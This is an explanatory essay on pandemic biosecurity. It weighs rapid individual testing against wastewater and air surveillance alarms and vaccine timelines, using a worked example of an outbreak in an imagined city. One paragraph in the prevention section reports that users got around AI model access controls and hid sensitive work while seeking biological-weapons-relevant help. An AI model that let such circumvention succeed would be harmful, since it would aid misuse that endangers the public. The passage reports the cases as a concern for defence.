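# Rapid point-of-need pathogen detection as a layer of biosecurity

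## The four layers and the argument for individual testing

Biosecurity is the protection of people, animals and crops against dangerous biological agents, whether these come from nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. Protection against human pandemics has four layers. *Prevention* means keeping people from making or releasing a dangerous pathogen, or from catching one from animals. An *alarm* is a population-level signal, for example from wastewater, that a pathogen is spreading, but it does not identify who is infected. *Detection* means finding out whether a particular person is infected now. *Neutralisation* means using medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and antibodies) to prevent or treat infection.

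Rapid point-of-need testing belongs to the detection layer. The point of need is the place where someone will act on the result, such as a home, clinic, workplace or border, rather than a distant laboratory. These tests became familiar during Covid-19, when the UK, several other European countries and the US used them in ports, airports and homes, as Georgiou recounts in *Building the next generation of biosurveillance with Lab-on-Chip technology*. The hope is that in a future pandemic, perhaps a much worse one, fast tests could let parts of society stay open during the months before a vaccine is available.

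### One outbreak, seen from city hall

Suppose a single infected traveller brings a new respiratory virus to a city of one million people, and each infected person infects two others on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R, and they call its value before any immunity or control measures R0. An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. If the two new infections happen about four days after the first, the number of infections doubles every four days (the doubling time). After ten doublings, or 40 days, the total is about 1,000. Nine more doublings, or another 36 days, would take it past 500,000, though in reality growth slows as fewer people remain to infect.

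Prevention has already failed when this story begins. If it had worked, the city's health director would have had nothing to find out about and nothing to decide. That is why prevention is the best of the layers, and also why nobody gets much credit for it.

On day 40, laboratory staff running metagenomic sequencing on the city's sewage notice an unfamiliar sequence whose share keeps growing. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it is pathogen-agnostic (able to find a pathogen that nobody specified in advance). The National Academies' *Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2023) says the key advantage of monitoring sewage is that it works without clinical testing, even when some infections are mild or cause no symptoms. The health director now knows that something is spreading and roughly how fast, which is enough to warn hospitals,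 order protective equipment and set vaccine developers to work. But this information does not help the director decide which 1,000 residents out of a million should stay at home.

A biodefence glossary from the National Academies lists two ways an alarm can be wrong, which are declaring an attack that never happened and failing to declare one that did. Tests on individuals can go wrong in the same two ways. A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. Say the director has a million tests with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, and every resident takes one on the same day. The tests find 800 of the 1,000 infected people and miss 200. About 5,000 of the 999,000 uninfected people also test positive, so only about one positive result in seven is right. That would be a poor basis for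 a doctor choosing a treatment, but it lets the health director ask some 5,800 people, instead of a million, to stay at home pending a second test.

Timing matters as much as accuracy. This example assumes that the infectious period, when an infected person can pass the virus on, lasts six days, from day 2 through day 7 after infection, and that symptoms start on day 5. About half of onward infections then happen before the carrier feels ill, which limits what the city can achieve by telling people to stay at home when they start to cough. Even if everyone complied, R would fall only from 2 to about 1, so the outbreak would stop growing but would not shrink. With an R0 of 3, R would fall to 1.5 and the outbreak would keep growing. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, also points out that some carriers never feel ill but are still contagious.

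The turnaround time, from taking a sample to having a result, uses up part of the six-day infectious period. A laboratory result that takes two days uses up a third of it, while a 15-minute home test uses up almost none.

Neutralisation comes last. If developers need 100 days after the alarm to produce a vaccine, infections have time to double 25 more times, far more than it would take to infect everyone in a city of one million. Once the vaccine arrives, the director can protect people without knowing who is infected, and can lift any remaining restrictions. The case for detection concerns what to do between the alarm and the vaccine's arrival.

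### The argument and its weak points

Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Prevention sometimes fails.
2. An alarm does not show who is infected.
3. Countermeasures come many doublings after the alarm.
4. A government that does not know who is infected can only restrict everyone or accept the spread.
5. Frequent, fast tests, followed by isolation of the people who test positive, can cut transmission enough.
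6. Therefore parts of society can stay open until countermeasures arrive.

Covid-19 showed that prevention sometimes fails. The evidence on how often it will fail is the record of spillovers from animals, laboratory accidents and gaps in the screening of DNA orders. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, a guide from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) expect failures to become more likely as bioengineering gets cheaper and AI models get better at biology.

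The second premise is nearly true by definition, though an alarm narrows the search more when fewer people share the sewer. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) proposes daily sequencing of sewage from arriving flights. A signal from a single aircraft would narrow the search to a few hundred passengers, but someone would still have to test them. Studies of how early and how locally wastewater monitoring picks up an outbreak are relevant to how much work remains for detection.

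Whether countermeasures come too late depends on how fast the pathogen spreads. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares the American and G7 goal of a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus with the spread of the Omicron variant of Covid-19. One hundred days after scientists sequenced Omicron, it had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. If infections instead doubled every 30 days, they would double just over three times in 100 days, growing from 1,000 to about 10,000, and a vaccine on that schedule would reach nearly everyone in time. The relevant evidence is therefore how long each step from genome to injection takes and which steps developers could shorten.

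The fourth premise describes much of what happened in early 2020, but it is too strong as worded. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that American testing had found less than 1% of the country's infections by March 2020, and argues that governments without widespread testing fell back on lockdowns and travel restrictions. By 17 March, the US had tested around 400 people per million and South Korea more than 5,000, and IFP credits South Korea with flattening its epidemic while keeping social disruption manageable. But South Korea also traced contacts, so the comparison does not show how much testing contributed. Some measures, such as respirators and cleaner indoor air, also work without anyone knowing who is infected. The premise would hold if it said only that governments without tests cannot target isolation at people who spread the disease before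 they feel ill. The value of this targeting depends on how well untargeted measures work and how burdensome they are.

Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. To push R below 1, a city must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of onward infections. That threshold is half when R is 2, two thirds when R is 3 and nine tenths when R is 10. Esvelt thinks that daily testing of the entire population with a rapid, sensitive and specific test could in principle be enough to control most pandemic agents. He adds that the test must turn positive before the person is at peak contagiousness and that most infected people must be willing to isolate, "neither of which is guaranteed".

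In the imagined city, the plan can fail if either condition is only partly met. If the test turns positive only after half of a person's onward infections have happened, R stays at 1 even when every carrier isolates immediately. If the test is early and perfect but half of the carriers still go to work, R is also 1. With both shortfalls, testing prevents only a quarter of infections, which leaves R at 1.5. The outbreak still grows, but more slowly. Its doubling time rises from four days to about seven, and the climb from 1,000 infections to half the city takes roughly 25 days longer.

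Esvelt also sees a supply problem, because someone has to develop, manufacture and distribute the tests faster than the pathogen spreads. He thinks this may be achievable for some agents. Where daily testing of everyone isn't feasible, as he expects in much of the world, tracing the contacts of each positive case makes each test more useful. He doubts that even the best tracing could keep up with influenza, which often passes to the next person about two and a half days after infection. Relevant evidence includes measurements of when tests turn positive relative to contagiousness, data on who isolates and who cannot afford to, and the results of mass-testing campaigns during the Covid-19 pandemic.

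The conclusion applies only to *parts* of society, which can stay open even if testing fails to bring R below 1 across the city. A screened site is a workplace, school, event or vehicle that people may enter only after a recent negative test. On day 40, when one resident in 1,000 is infected, there is about a 39% chance that at least one person in a workplace of 500 arrives infected. Screening at the door with the 80% test cuts the chance that an infected person gets in to about 10%. If the outbreak grows until one resident in 20 is infected, about 25 infected people arrive and the same test misses about five of them. Screening protects a site best while infections are rare, so the most relevant trials are those that report how much virus was circulating outside the site.

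Speed also matters when screening people at the door. IFP argues that a 15-minute wait requires advance planning and a place for people to stand, and may deter managers from screening at all, while a one-minute test would be much easier to fit in.

The argument also suits some pathogens better than others. RAND (2025), a US research organisation, distinguishes three catastrophic scenarios. In the *fast* scenario, a lethal pathogen spreads rapidly from person to person. The argument is meant for this case, and the main difficulty is supplying enough tests. In the *silent* scenario, the pathogen infects much of the population before anyone shows visible symptoms. Tests would be most valuable here because carriers have no other way to learn they are infected, but nobody can design a test until the pathogen has been noticed, so testing depends on the alarm. In the *saturating* scenario, the pathogen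 multiplies and persists in the environment. If people catch it mainly from their surroundings, isolating carriers leaves the main source in place, and the fifth premise fails however good the test is.

### What other schemes mean by "detection"

Most published schemes divide the work differently from the four layers used here. The word "detection" causes the most confusion, because many authors use it to mean the alarm.

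Esvelt's scheme has three parts. *Delay* keeps dangerous knowledge and materials from people who might misuse them. *Detect* means early warning through untargeted sequencing at airports and other travel hubs. SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, likewise describes it on its website as "reliable early warning". Tests of individuals come under *Defend*, alongside protective equipment for essential workers. This makes sense because a positive test that keeps someone at home prevents infections, as a respirator does, while a sequencing result from an airport sewer prevents none until people respond to it.

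*The Four Pillars*, a 2025 essay by Snyder-Beattie, proposes four defences for when prevention fails: protective equipment, "biohardening" (barriers, filters and sterilisation that keep pathogens out of buildings), detection and medical countermeasures. Snyder-Beattie leads the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In his plan, detection is meant to warn of something like an airborne HIV, which could infect most of the world before anyone saw the danger. His target is for the world to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it. If infections double every three days, he estimates that this means recognising it when about 0.1% of the population is infected, the same share as in the imagined city on day 40. A city could meet this target without any resident learning whether they carry the pathogen.

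Individual testing is not one of that essay's pillars, and leaving it out amounts to a competing answer to the fourth premise. Critical workers go out in respirators, everyone else stays in protected buildings, and neither group has to know who is infected. This is a plan for surviving a catastrophe, in which most people are at home anyway. Individual testing is meant to keep schools and offices running, which is a more ambitious social goal and requires more capable technology.

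Scharfman and Strahle draw on both Esvelt and the four pillars for their own stack: Delay, Detect, Withstand and Combat, with field-building and policy as two supporting layers. Like the scheme used here, theirs has four main layers, but it divides them differently, with a separate layer for withstanding a pathogen and none for testing individuals. The course outline that accompanies *Blocking Transmission*, a unit of BlueDot Impact's biosecurity course, does list "Rapid individual testing" as one of three options for further study in the unit on detecting early infections, alongside national biosurveillance and sequencing technology.

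Official and academic plans have a similar emphasis. The UK government's biological security strategy has a Detect pillar, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on US policy, has a detection chapter about monitoring systems.

| Scheme | Its layers | What "detection" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Esvelt | Delay, Detect, Defend | Early warning by sequencing; tests of individuals come under Defend |
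| Snyder-Beattie | Protective equipment, biohardening, detection, medical countermeasures | Early warning of any pathogen |
| BlueDot Impact course | Preventing, detecting, blocking transmission, exiting the pandemic | Surveillance and sequencing, with individual testing as an option |
| UK government | Understand, Prevent, Detect, Respond | Finding, characterising and reporting risks as they emerge |
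| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | Prevention, Detection, Attribution, Readiness and Response, Resilience | Biological monitoring systems |

IFP's plan for the US Department of Defense comes closer to separating the two. One layer contains tests of individuals and the environment for many known pathogens at once, and another contains wastewater and "sentinel" sequencing. But sentinel sequencing also samples individuals, such as front-line troops, to warn everybody else. A test's layer therefore depends on how the result is used rather than on the sample. A swab from a soldier's nose belongs to the alarm layer if analysts use it to learn what is going around, and to the detection layer if the soldier stays in quarters because of the result.

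### Whether the layer is missing

Supporters of individual testing often add that it is the missing layer. This claim is separate from the argument above, whose premises could all hold in a country that already has plenty of tests. A country could also lack tests that would not help it.

The United States offers decent evidence for the claim. According to IFP, the country has no coordinating national plan for diagnostics, and the first over-the-counter rapid test for Covid-19 took eight months to receive emergency authorisation. During the 2024 outbreak of H5N1 bird flu, with 442 cattle herds and 44 people infected, Americans still had no rapid home test specific to that virus by November. Companies that make such tests struggle between emergencies. Lucira won approval for the first over-the-counter combined test for Covid-19 and flu in February 2023, on the day it filed for bankruptcy. A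 white paper on emerging pathogens from Grand Challenges, a family of global health research programmes, describes the development of diagnostics as still tied to one pathogen at a time and dependent on laboratories, with the worst gaps in low- and middle-income countries.

IFP's *How at-home rapid tests could prevent the next pandemic* notes, however, that the US biodefence strategy of 2022 already makes rapid diagnostics a top priority and sets a goal of low-cost, point-of-need tests within 90 days. BARDA, the federal agency that funds medical countermeasures, aims for more than 100 million tests within 45 days of an emergency declaration. Large-scale supply is also achievable once a test exists. Companies backed by RADx, the government's programme for speeding up Covid-19 diagnostics, supplied more than 6.7 billion tests to the American market between late 2020 and the end of 2022.

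The word "missing" is therefore about right for the readiness but too strong for the idea. Plans exist and the factories have run before, but a city facing an unfamiliar virus would still have no test for it on day 40. Even the 45-day goal would be slow for a fast pathogen. In the imagined city, infections would pass half the population nine days before the tests were due.

In a separate article, IFP also calls another layer, early detection, "sorely neglected". By early detection it means monitoring for new pathogens, and it complains that monitoring of H5N1 still lags by months. Such delays hold back the other layers too, because nobody can start designing a test for a new virus until someone has noticed it.

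## What prevention and alarms can do, and where they fail

The main barriers in the prevention layer are screening of DNA orders, laboratory safety rules, treaties and, more recently, safeguards on AI models.

Researchers buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen their orders compare each one with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. In *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens*, Kaufman (2024), who leads SecureBio's work on early warning, described dozens of companies selling synthetic DNA, many with inadequate screening. He also noted that benchtop machines for making DNA were becoming more practical. Screening will therefore have to cover these machines as well as suppliers.

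Safety rules make laboratory accidents less common but don't eliminate them. In 2004 workers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS, and the infection spread to people outside. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, calls a laboratory origin for Covid-19 "plausible, though unproven".

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining it. By July 2026 the UN, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UK government had also commented on how to govern mirror life, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*, a newsletter about catastrophic biological risks. Nobody has yet created mirror life, which would consist of organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these organisms. Such statements can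 guide scientists who want to behave responsibly, but they have little influence on a state working in secret.

AI companies try to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Tabarrok reports that Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 described five cases in which researchers' work with its models might have helped someone develop such weapons. Some users had got around access controls and hidden sensitive parts of their work. Some of the safeguards seem to have worked, but Tabarrok points out that nobody knows how many attempts there were, so the five cases could be most of them or a small fraction. He also worries about models whose weights anyone can download, because no company controls how people use them. The models are good enough for misuse to matter. SecureBio, which tests them for biological risks, says the best now outscore every human expert it has tested in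 the expert's own field.

None of these barriers affects spillover, in which an animal pathogen infects a person. In mid-2026, an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, was growing. Monitoring animals might give some warning of spillover, but it also has gaps. A variant of H5N1 bird flu called D1.1 spread among North American wild birds for about three months before anyone identified it in September 2024, according to a study led by Matthew Scotch and summarised in the Pandora Report (2026).

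Prevention can reduce the number of outbreaks, but a government that assumes it will always work has no plan for the next natural virus, let alone for an attack by a hostile state.

### From a sample to a decision

Sewage is the cheapest sample per person for an alarm system to monitor, because one bottle can represent a whole city. But sewage also dilutes the pathogen's genetic material. Kaufman estimates that when 1% of residents have caught Covid-19 in the past week, about one in ten million genetic fragments sequenced from their sewage comes from the virus. For influenza, the share is ten to a hundred times smaller.

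His team reads one to two billion fragments from a typical sample. He estimates that these would include 100 to 200 fragments of the Covid-19 virus if 1% of residents had caught it that week, but only about one to 20 of influenza at the same infection rate. At 0.1%, they would include 10 to 20 Covid-19 fragments and quite possibly no influenza.

Nasal swabs contain far more of a respiratory virus than sewage does. Kaufman's team sequences pooled swabs from many volunteers. In a pool of 200 people, with the same 1% infected in the past week, about one fragment in 5,000 would come from the Covid-19 virus, 2,000 times the share in sewage. But swabs are hard to collect. His team collected about 30 an hour by approaching people in busy public places. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a pool of 200 has only an 18% chance of including an infected person. For a 95% chance, the team would need about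 3,000 swabs, or 100 hours of collecting. SecureBio (2026) had gathered more than 16,000 swabs in Boston by March, three quarters of them in that winter's respiratory season.

Testing waste from aircraft toilets is a promising compromise between the two. SecureBio, working with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo, found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the genetic material in aircraft waste than in city sewage, though it calls the result preliminary. *A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot* describes a six-month trial at one American and one British airport, which showed that two countries can run such a programme jointly. But most of the evidence for monitoring aviation wastewater still concerns the Covid-19 virus, and *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness* warns against assuming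 that monitoring will work as well for other pathogens.

Hospital patients are the remaining source of samples. They are few and come in only after falling ill, but doctors can examine the person each sample came from. Threat Net, a proposed American network, would sequence samples from patients at hospitals covering 30% of the population.

Whatever the sample, laboratory staff then extract the genetic material, enrich it for viruses and sequence it. They have to decide how wide a range of pathogens to look for. PCR, the standard laboratory method, copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. It is sensitive and cheap, but it finds only what staff have chosen to look for. Fully untargeted sequencing can find anything, but it also reads billions of irrelevant fragments. Capture sequencing lies in between. It uses molecular probes to pull out material resembling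 any of a long list of viruses, so it covers many pathogens at once but might miss one unlike everything on the list.

Software then sorts the results. It can match fragments to known viruses, look for signs of genetic engineering, or look for sequences that become more common from one sample to the next. The last method comes closest to being pathogen-agnostic, because a pathogen that causes a pandemic has to spread. But it takes several samples to see a trend. With a three-day doubling time, infections grow about fivefold between weekly samples, which is easy to see, but only once there are enough fragments to count. Analysts check whatever the software flags. SecureBio now uses AI models for the first round of checks, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%.

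A detection can be hard to confirm. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes how Biobot, an American wastewater-testing company, investigated rubella it found at one site while monitoring the 2026 football World Cup. The virus appeared nowhere else, and its concentration stayed flat, whereas an outbreak would have grown or faded. Its sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratory work. An online search showed that a facility in the area served by that sewer makes rubella antibodies and viral proteins. Biobot concluded that the virus most likely came from a research facility rather than a patient, but could not confirm this as it wanted to because it had no validated PCR test for rubella in wastewater.

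SecureBio faced a similar puzzle in November 2025, when it found mumps in a sewer downstream of an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller. A cruder method would have detected mumps but could not have distinguished this case from an outbreak.

The last step is a decision by a health department. After Biobot found something worrying, it took less than 12 hours on average to tell its partners, not counting the time to ship and sequence the sample. Health officials then asked how confident they should be in a result at low concentration, what a positive meant and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. Matus and Harrison admit they underestimated this part of the work more than any other.

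### What the running systems pick up

As of October 2025, SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* listed twenty American cities in CASPER, its wastewater network with university partners. The network's most impressive result is detecting a single measles case among more than a million people sharing a sewer system. By March 2026 it had found measles 21 times. SecureBio cautions that these detections don't show how sensitive the system is, because it doesn't know how often measles was present but missed. Recognising a familiar virus from a few fragments is also much easier than recognising that an unfamiliar one is spreading.

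Speed has been the network's weak point. SecureBio says it usually takes 14 days to get from a sample to an actionable result. Its record in March 2026 was seven days, for a measles sample collected on the 9th and reported to a local health partner on the 16th. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut the time to three days within a year. Most of the time saved should come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better use of computers, none of which requires a scientific breakthrough.

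Biobot's World Cup programme was shorter and more focused. Over ten weeks, the company and researchers at Baylor College of Medicine used capture sequencing, with a panel for more than 3,000 viruses, on 579 samples from 14 sites serving about 14 million people. They found 983 viral species, 133 of them relevant to human health. In Houston, the amount of Covid-19 virus in sewage closely tracked emergency department visits (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also found measles, both where doctors had reported cases and where they had not.

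The programme found no Ebola or similar viruses, although a very large Ebola outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo. This is reassuring, as Matus and Harrison say, but only to the extent that the method can detect a handful of infected people among a million. That ability varies by virus, and some viruses barely appear in human waste.

Air sampling does not depend on what people excrete. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (Gratalo, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports on air samplers that ran near the customs and immigration areas of airports in San Francisco, Newark, Washington and Dallas between October 2023 and August 2024. Of 460 usable samples, 98.3% contained the Covid-19 virus and 17.2% contained influenza A.

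For influenza, the share of positive air samples rose and fell with national clinical figures (a correlation of 0.86) and with swabs from travellers (0.73), and less closely with aviation wastewater (0.48). For Covid-19, the amount of virus in the air did not correlate significantly with any of these. A sampler that is positive almost every day cannot show when something new arrives, so researchers have to sequence the virus to look for new variants.

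Two new variants appeared in airport air samples about six weeks later than in aviation wastewater from the same airports. If infections double every four days, they double more than ten times in six weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because one airport's wastewater came from individual aircraft and another's from tanks that mix waste from many flights. Some signals appeared in the air before they appeared in the mixed tanks, though. Airport air also contains the breath of staff and domestic travellers, so a positive sample does not show that anyone brought the virus from abroad. Gratalo and colleagues want researchers to establish air samplers' detection limits under realistic conditions before anyone deploys them widely.

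Britain is at an earlier stage. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has monitored English sewage for polio for four years. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) announced a £3 million expansion of the PRISM programme, which tests one sample for many pathogens. Barron's *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity* reports that dozens of countries now have some kind of wastewater programme. Most surveillance spending still goes on known diseases, though, and a country can track influenza and polio very well but have no way to detect a new pathogen.

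### Nine doublings

In the four-pillars essay, Snyder-Beattie aims to recognise a new pathogen when about 0.1% of the population has caught it. The number of people infected would then have to double about nine times to reach half the population. If each doubling takes three days, that leaves 27 days. A simple model in which growth gradually slows gives about 30 days, which is the month he asks for.

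Those 27 days start when somebody recognises the threat, and by then the decisive sample may be two weeks old. The table shows the effect of this delay with a three-day doubling time. The second and third columns assume that staff collect the decisive sample when 0.1% of people have been infected. The last column gives the percentage infected at which they would have to collect it to meet the target.

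| Sample to result | Infected when the result arrives | Time left before half are infected | Level at sampling needed to meet the 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.5% | 13 days | 1 in 25,000 |
| 7 days | 0.5% | 20 days | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 days | 0.2% | 24 days | 1 in 2,000 |

Sensitivity is expensive because, by Kaufman's rule of thumb, finding a pathogen at a tenth of the prevalence takes ten times as much sequencing or swabbing. Cutting the delay from 14 days to three is therefore worth as much against this virus as a 13-fold increase in sequencing, so SecureBio's push for speed looks like a good use of money. Kaufman estimated in 2024 that about $10 million a year could pay for a system able to detect a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 had been infected. He stressed how uncertain this estimate was, and no real pandemic has yet tested it.

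The time gained also depends heavily on how fast the pathogen spreads. An alarm at 0.1% leaves 18 days before the halfway mark if infections double every two days, and about nine weeks if they double every week. A vaccine that arrives 100 days after the alarm would come before the halfway mark only if infections took at least 11 days to double. If they double faster, the alarm has to set off some other response.

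### How much earlier than a doctor?

The comparisons so far are between an alarm and no warning at all. But hospitals already provide some warning, at no extra cost, when patients arrive with an unusual illness. The case against spending heavily on alarms is that they may not warn us much earlier than hospitals do.

Ordinary clinical discovery of Covid-19 took something like 50 to 80 days. The virus was probably circulating in Hubei by some point between mid-October and mid-November 2019. A cluster of hospital patients from 8 December onwards led to testing, and Chinese scientists identified the new coronavirus on 7 January 2020. A more contagious or more severe virus would fill hospital beds sooner. China had reported 44 cases to the WHO by 3 January, and in a simple simulation, a virus as contagious as measles puts that many people in hospital after about 30 days. Threat Net's designers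 expected a 95% chance of detecting a virus like the one that causes Covid-19 within 50 days. Such a system could detect an outbreak a few weeks or a few days before alert doctors would, and for the fastest-spreading outbreaks it could gain no time.

Signals also differ in how convincing they are. A ward full of patients with an unexplained pneumonia is hard to dismiss, but a few hundred unusual genetic fragments from a sewer might come from a vaccine, a laboratory or a contaminated sample, and somebody has to rule those out first. If a sewage alarm goes off on day 10 of an outbreak and takes a week to confirm, it gains no time over hospitals that notice the same outbreak on day 15.

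After an alarm, somebody has to act. Sixteen days passed between the identification of the coronavirus and the closure of Wuhan on 23 January, and the WHO declared an international emergency a week after that. At a four-day doubling time, infections grow 16-fold in 16 days. An alarm that arrives two weeks earlier helps little if officials spend those two weeks deciding whether to believe it. People who run alarms seem to agree. Gratalo and colleagues call for clear triggers for a public health response, and Matus and Harrison think response now needs investment more than sequencing does.

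Cost is another, weaker objection. Suppose the UK sequenced a swab from 1% of its population every day, or about 680,000 people. At $1,500 a test, the figure in Threat Net's plans, this would cost about $370 billion a year. Pooling the swabs would be far cheaper. On Kaufman's figures, if one person in 100,000 had caught a virus like Covid-19 in the past week, a single large sequencing run on pooled swabs would still contain about 3,600 fragments of it. The disposable part for such a run has a list price of $16,000, or about $6 million a year for daily runs. The main burden would be collecting the swabs. If each team collected 30 an hour, it would take more than 2,800 teams working eight hours a day, which is why sewage remains attractive even though pathogens are diluted in it.

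An alarm that caught only 30% of new pandemics could still be worth buying if it were cheap enough, although it would be hard to persuade a finance ministry to fund a system that usually fails.

The better answer to the sceptics is that clinical discovery depends on symptoms. Kaufman presents his system as a defence against "stealth pandemics" caused by silent pathogens. In the imagined city, half the residents have been infected by about day 76. If the virus took three months to cause symptoms, even the first traveller would still feel well on that day. Improving hospitals would not help, because nobody would be ill from the virus yet. Mild, cold-like first symptoms would have much the same effect, since doctors would have no reason to look further.

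Sceptics of early warning tend to accept this, so the remaining disagreement is about how likely silent pathogens are compared with fast ones, and nobody has a good estimate of that. For a fast and obvious disease, an alarm's lead over hospitals is probably small, and the money might do more good if spent on plans that let officials act sooner. The exception is when a government suspects an outbreak in a country that will not share information, because sampling travellers from that region may be the only way to find out. For a silent disease, an alarm is close to indispensable and could come months or even years before the first diagnosis.

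### From a sequence to a test

An alarm that works also provides the pathogen's genetic sequence, which is the first thing a test developer needs. To make a PCR test, scientists choose a stretch of the sequence that other organisms do not share and order short pieces of DNA, called primers, that bind to either end of it. Genome fragments from sewage can be enough for this. The scientists must then check that the test detects the pathogen in real samples and stays negative when it is absent.

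Untargeted sequencing is an expensive way to look for one virus in thousands of people, but once the virus's sequence is known, PCR can do it cheaply. SecureBio regards PCR as unmatched for scaling up the search for a specific target, and says it is discussing ways to shorten the gap between identifying a new threat and deploying a validated test. That gap matters even for a familiar virus. Biobot knew it had found rubella but still lacked a validated test for the kind of sample it had.

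Examining the first people to test positive would also show things that sewage cannot, such as how ill the infection makes them and whether they need treatment. With a silent pathogen, they might be the first patients identified anywhere. With a fast one, developers could get the sequence from a hospital patient, as they did with Covid-19, so the alarm helps them only if it comes first. Developers need more than a sequence to make home tests that detect a virus's proteins, and manufacture and approval take more time in either case.

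Until a test exists, a health department can learn from a wastewater alarm that someone is infected, but not who. When the CASPER network found its single measles case, officials could learn only that somebody among more than a million people had measles. Biobot's 14 sites also served an average of about a million people each. Marc Johnson, a University of Missouri researcher who works with SecureBio, said in Scientific American's *The World Cup could be a petri dish for disease* (2026) that wastewater gives an "unbiased readout of the whole community, as opposed to individual patients".

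Sewage monitoring also works only where there are sewers. Roughly one American household in five has a septic tank, and much of the population of poorer countries uses latrines. Many of the places without sewers are rural, and in some of them people have the closest contact with wild animals and livestock. Swabs, hospital samples and air sampling can fill part of the gap. Gratalo and colleagues suggest air sampling for places such as ships where wastewater is hard to reach. But a village clinic is unlikely to have a sequencer or a team of swab collectors. There the first warning will probably come from a nurse who notices an unusual illness, and a test that works in the clinic would both raise the alarm and show who is infected.

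## Why vaccines and drugs arrive late

Scientists can start work on both a test and a vaccine once they have a pathogen's genetic sequence. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and within two days the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had designed a vaccine. Yet the first dose outside a clinical trial came on 8 December, 332 days after the genome was published.

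### From genome to immunity

To design an mRNA vaccine, scientists choose a viral protein for the immune system to recognise and write the genetic instructions for making it. They could do this in two days for COVID-19 because researchers had already spent years studying a related coronavirus, MERS. The vaccine then goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in a few dozen volunteers, and phase 2 measures immune responses in hundreds. In phase 3, researchers give tens of thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill.

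The table follows the two mRNA vaccines, from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech.

| Stage | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna settles its design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Moderna's first volunteer gets a dose | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Both phase 3 trials begin | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 9 November 2020 | 303 |
| UK regulators authorise it | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
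| First dose outside a trial | 8 December 2020 | 332 |
| First recipients have full protection | Early January 2021 | About 360 |

Trials took 238 of the 332 days, and the regulators' final step took 23. Manufacturing hardly appears in the table because companies made doses during the trials, with governments carrying much of the financial risk. The last row shows how long the body takes to respond to the vaccine. Some protection began about 12 days after the first Pfizer dose, but full protection required a second dose three weeks after the first, and then another week.

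Delivery to whole populations took far longer. At its peak in April 2021, the US gave about 3.4 million doses a day, or one for every 100 residents, so a single dose for everyone would have taken about 100 days even at that pace. The WHO wanted 40% of people in every country to be vaccinated by the end of 2021, nearly two years after the virus's genome was published. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) attributes the failure to meet that target to vaccine shortfalls. It estimates from officially reported deaths that vaccination still prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, but the vaccines couldn't protect people who caught the virus before doses reached them.

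A drug can arrive before or after a vaccine, depending on whether the drug already exists. Remdesivir, an antiviral developed for other viruses, had emergency authorisation in the US by day 111. Paxlovid, a pill Pfizer developed for Covid-19, did not receive it until day 711.

### What happens in 100 days

The 100 Days Mission, launched in 2021, aims to have tests, drugs and vaccines ready within 100 days of the identification of a pandemic threat. For a vaccine, "ready" means that it has emergency authorisation and is prepared for production at scale, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Mass vaccination could therefore begin on day 100. At the American pace of April 2021, it would take until about day 200 to give everyone one dose.

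Suppose infections double every three days and nothing slows them down. One hundred days is 33 doublings, and 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, so one case would become more than the world's population. Nearly all of those infections would come in the last 40 days, because the 20 doublings by day 60 would produce only about one million. Every three days that developers save would halve the number of people infected before the vaccine arrives.

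The mission's clock starts when somebody identifies the threat, and by then the virus is already spreading. Discussing the mission in *Rising biosecurity threats make shared science and technology critical for pandemic preparedness*, Ghani argues that a rapid response relies first on recognising a threat early. If 1,000 people already have the virus when the clock starts and infections double every three days, half the world would catch it within 22 doublings, or 66 days.

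Real epidemics slow down before they get that far. As people recover with some immunity, an infected person meets fewer people who can still catch the virus. If *s* is the share of people still susceptible, each case infects *R0* × *s* others. With an R0 of 3, the outbreak stops growing once two thirds of people are immune, although in the simplest models it goes on to infect about 94% before it dies out. The virus also runs out of people to infect within households and workplaces before it does in the wider population. People cut their contacts when they see others falling ill, and governments impose restrictions.

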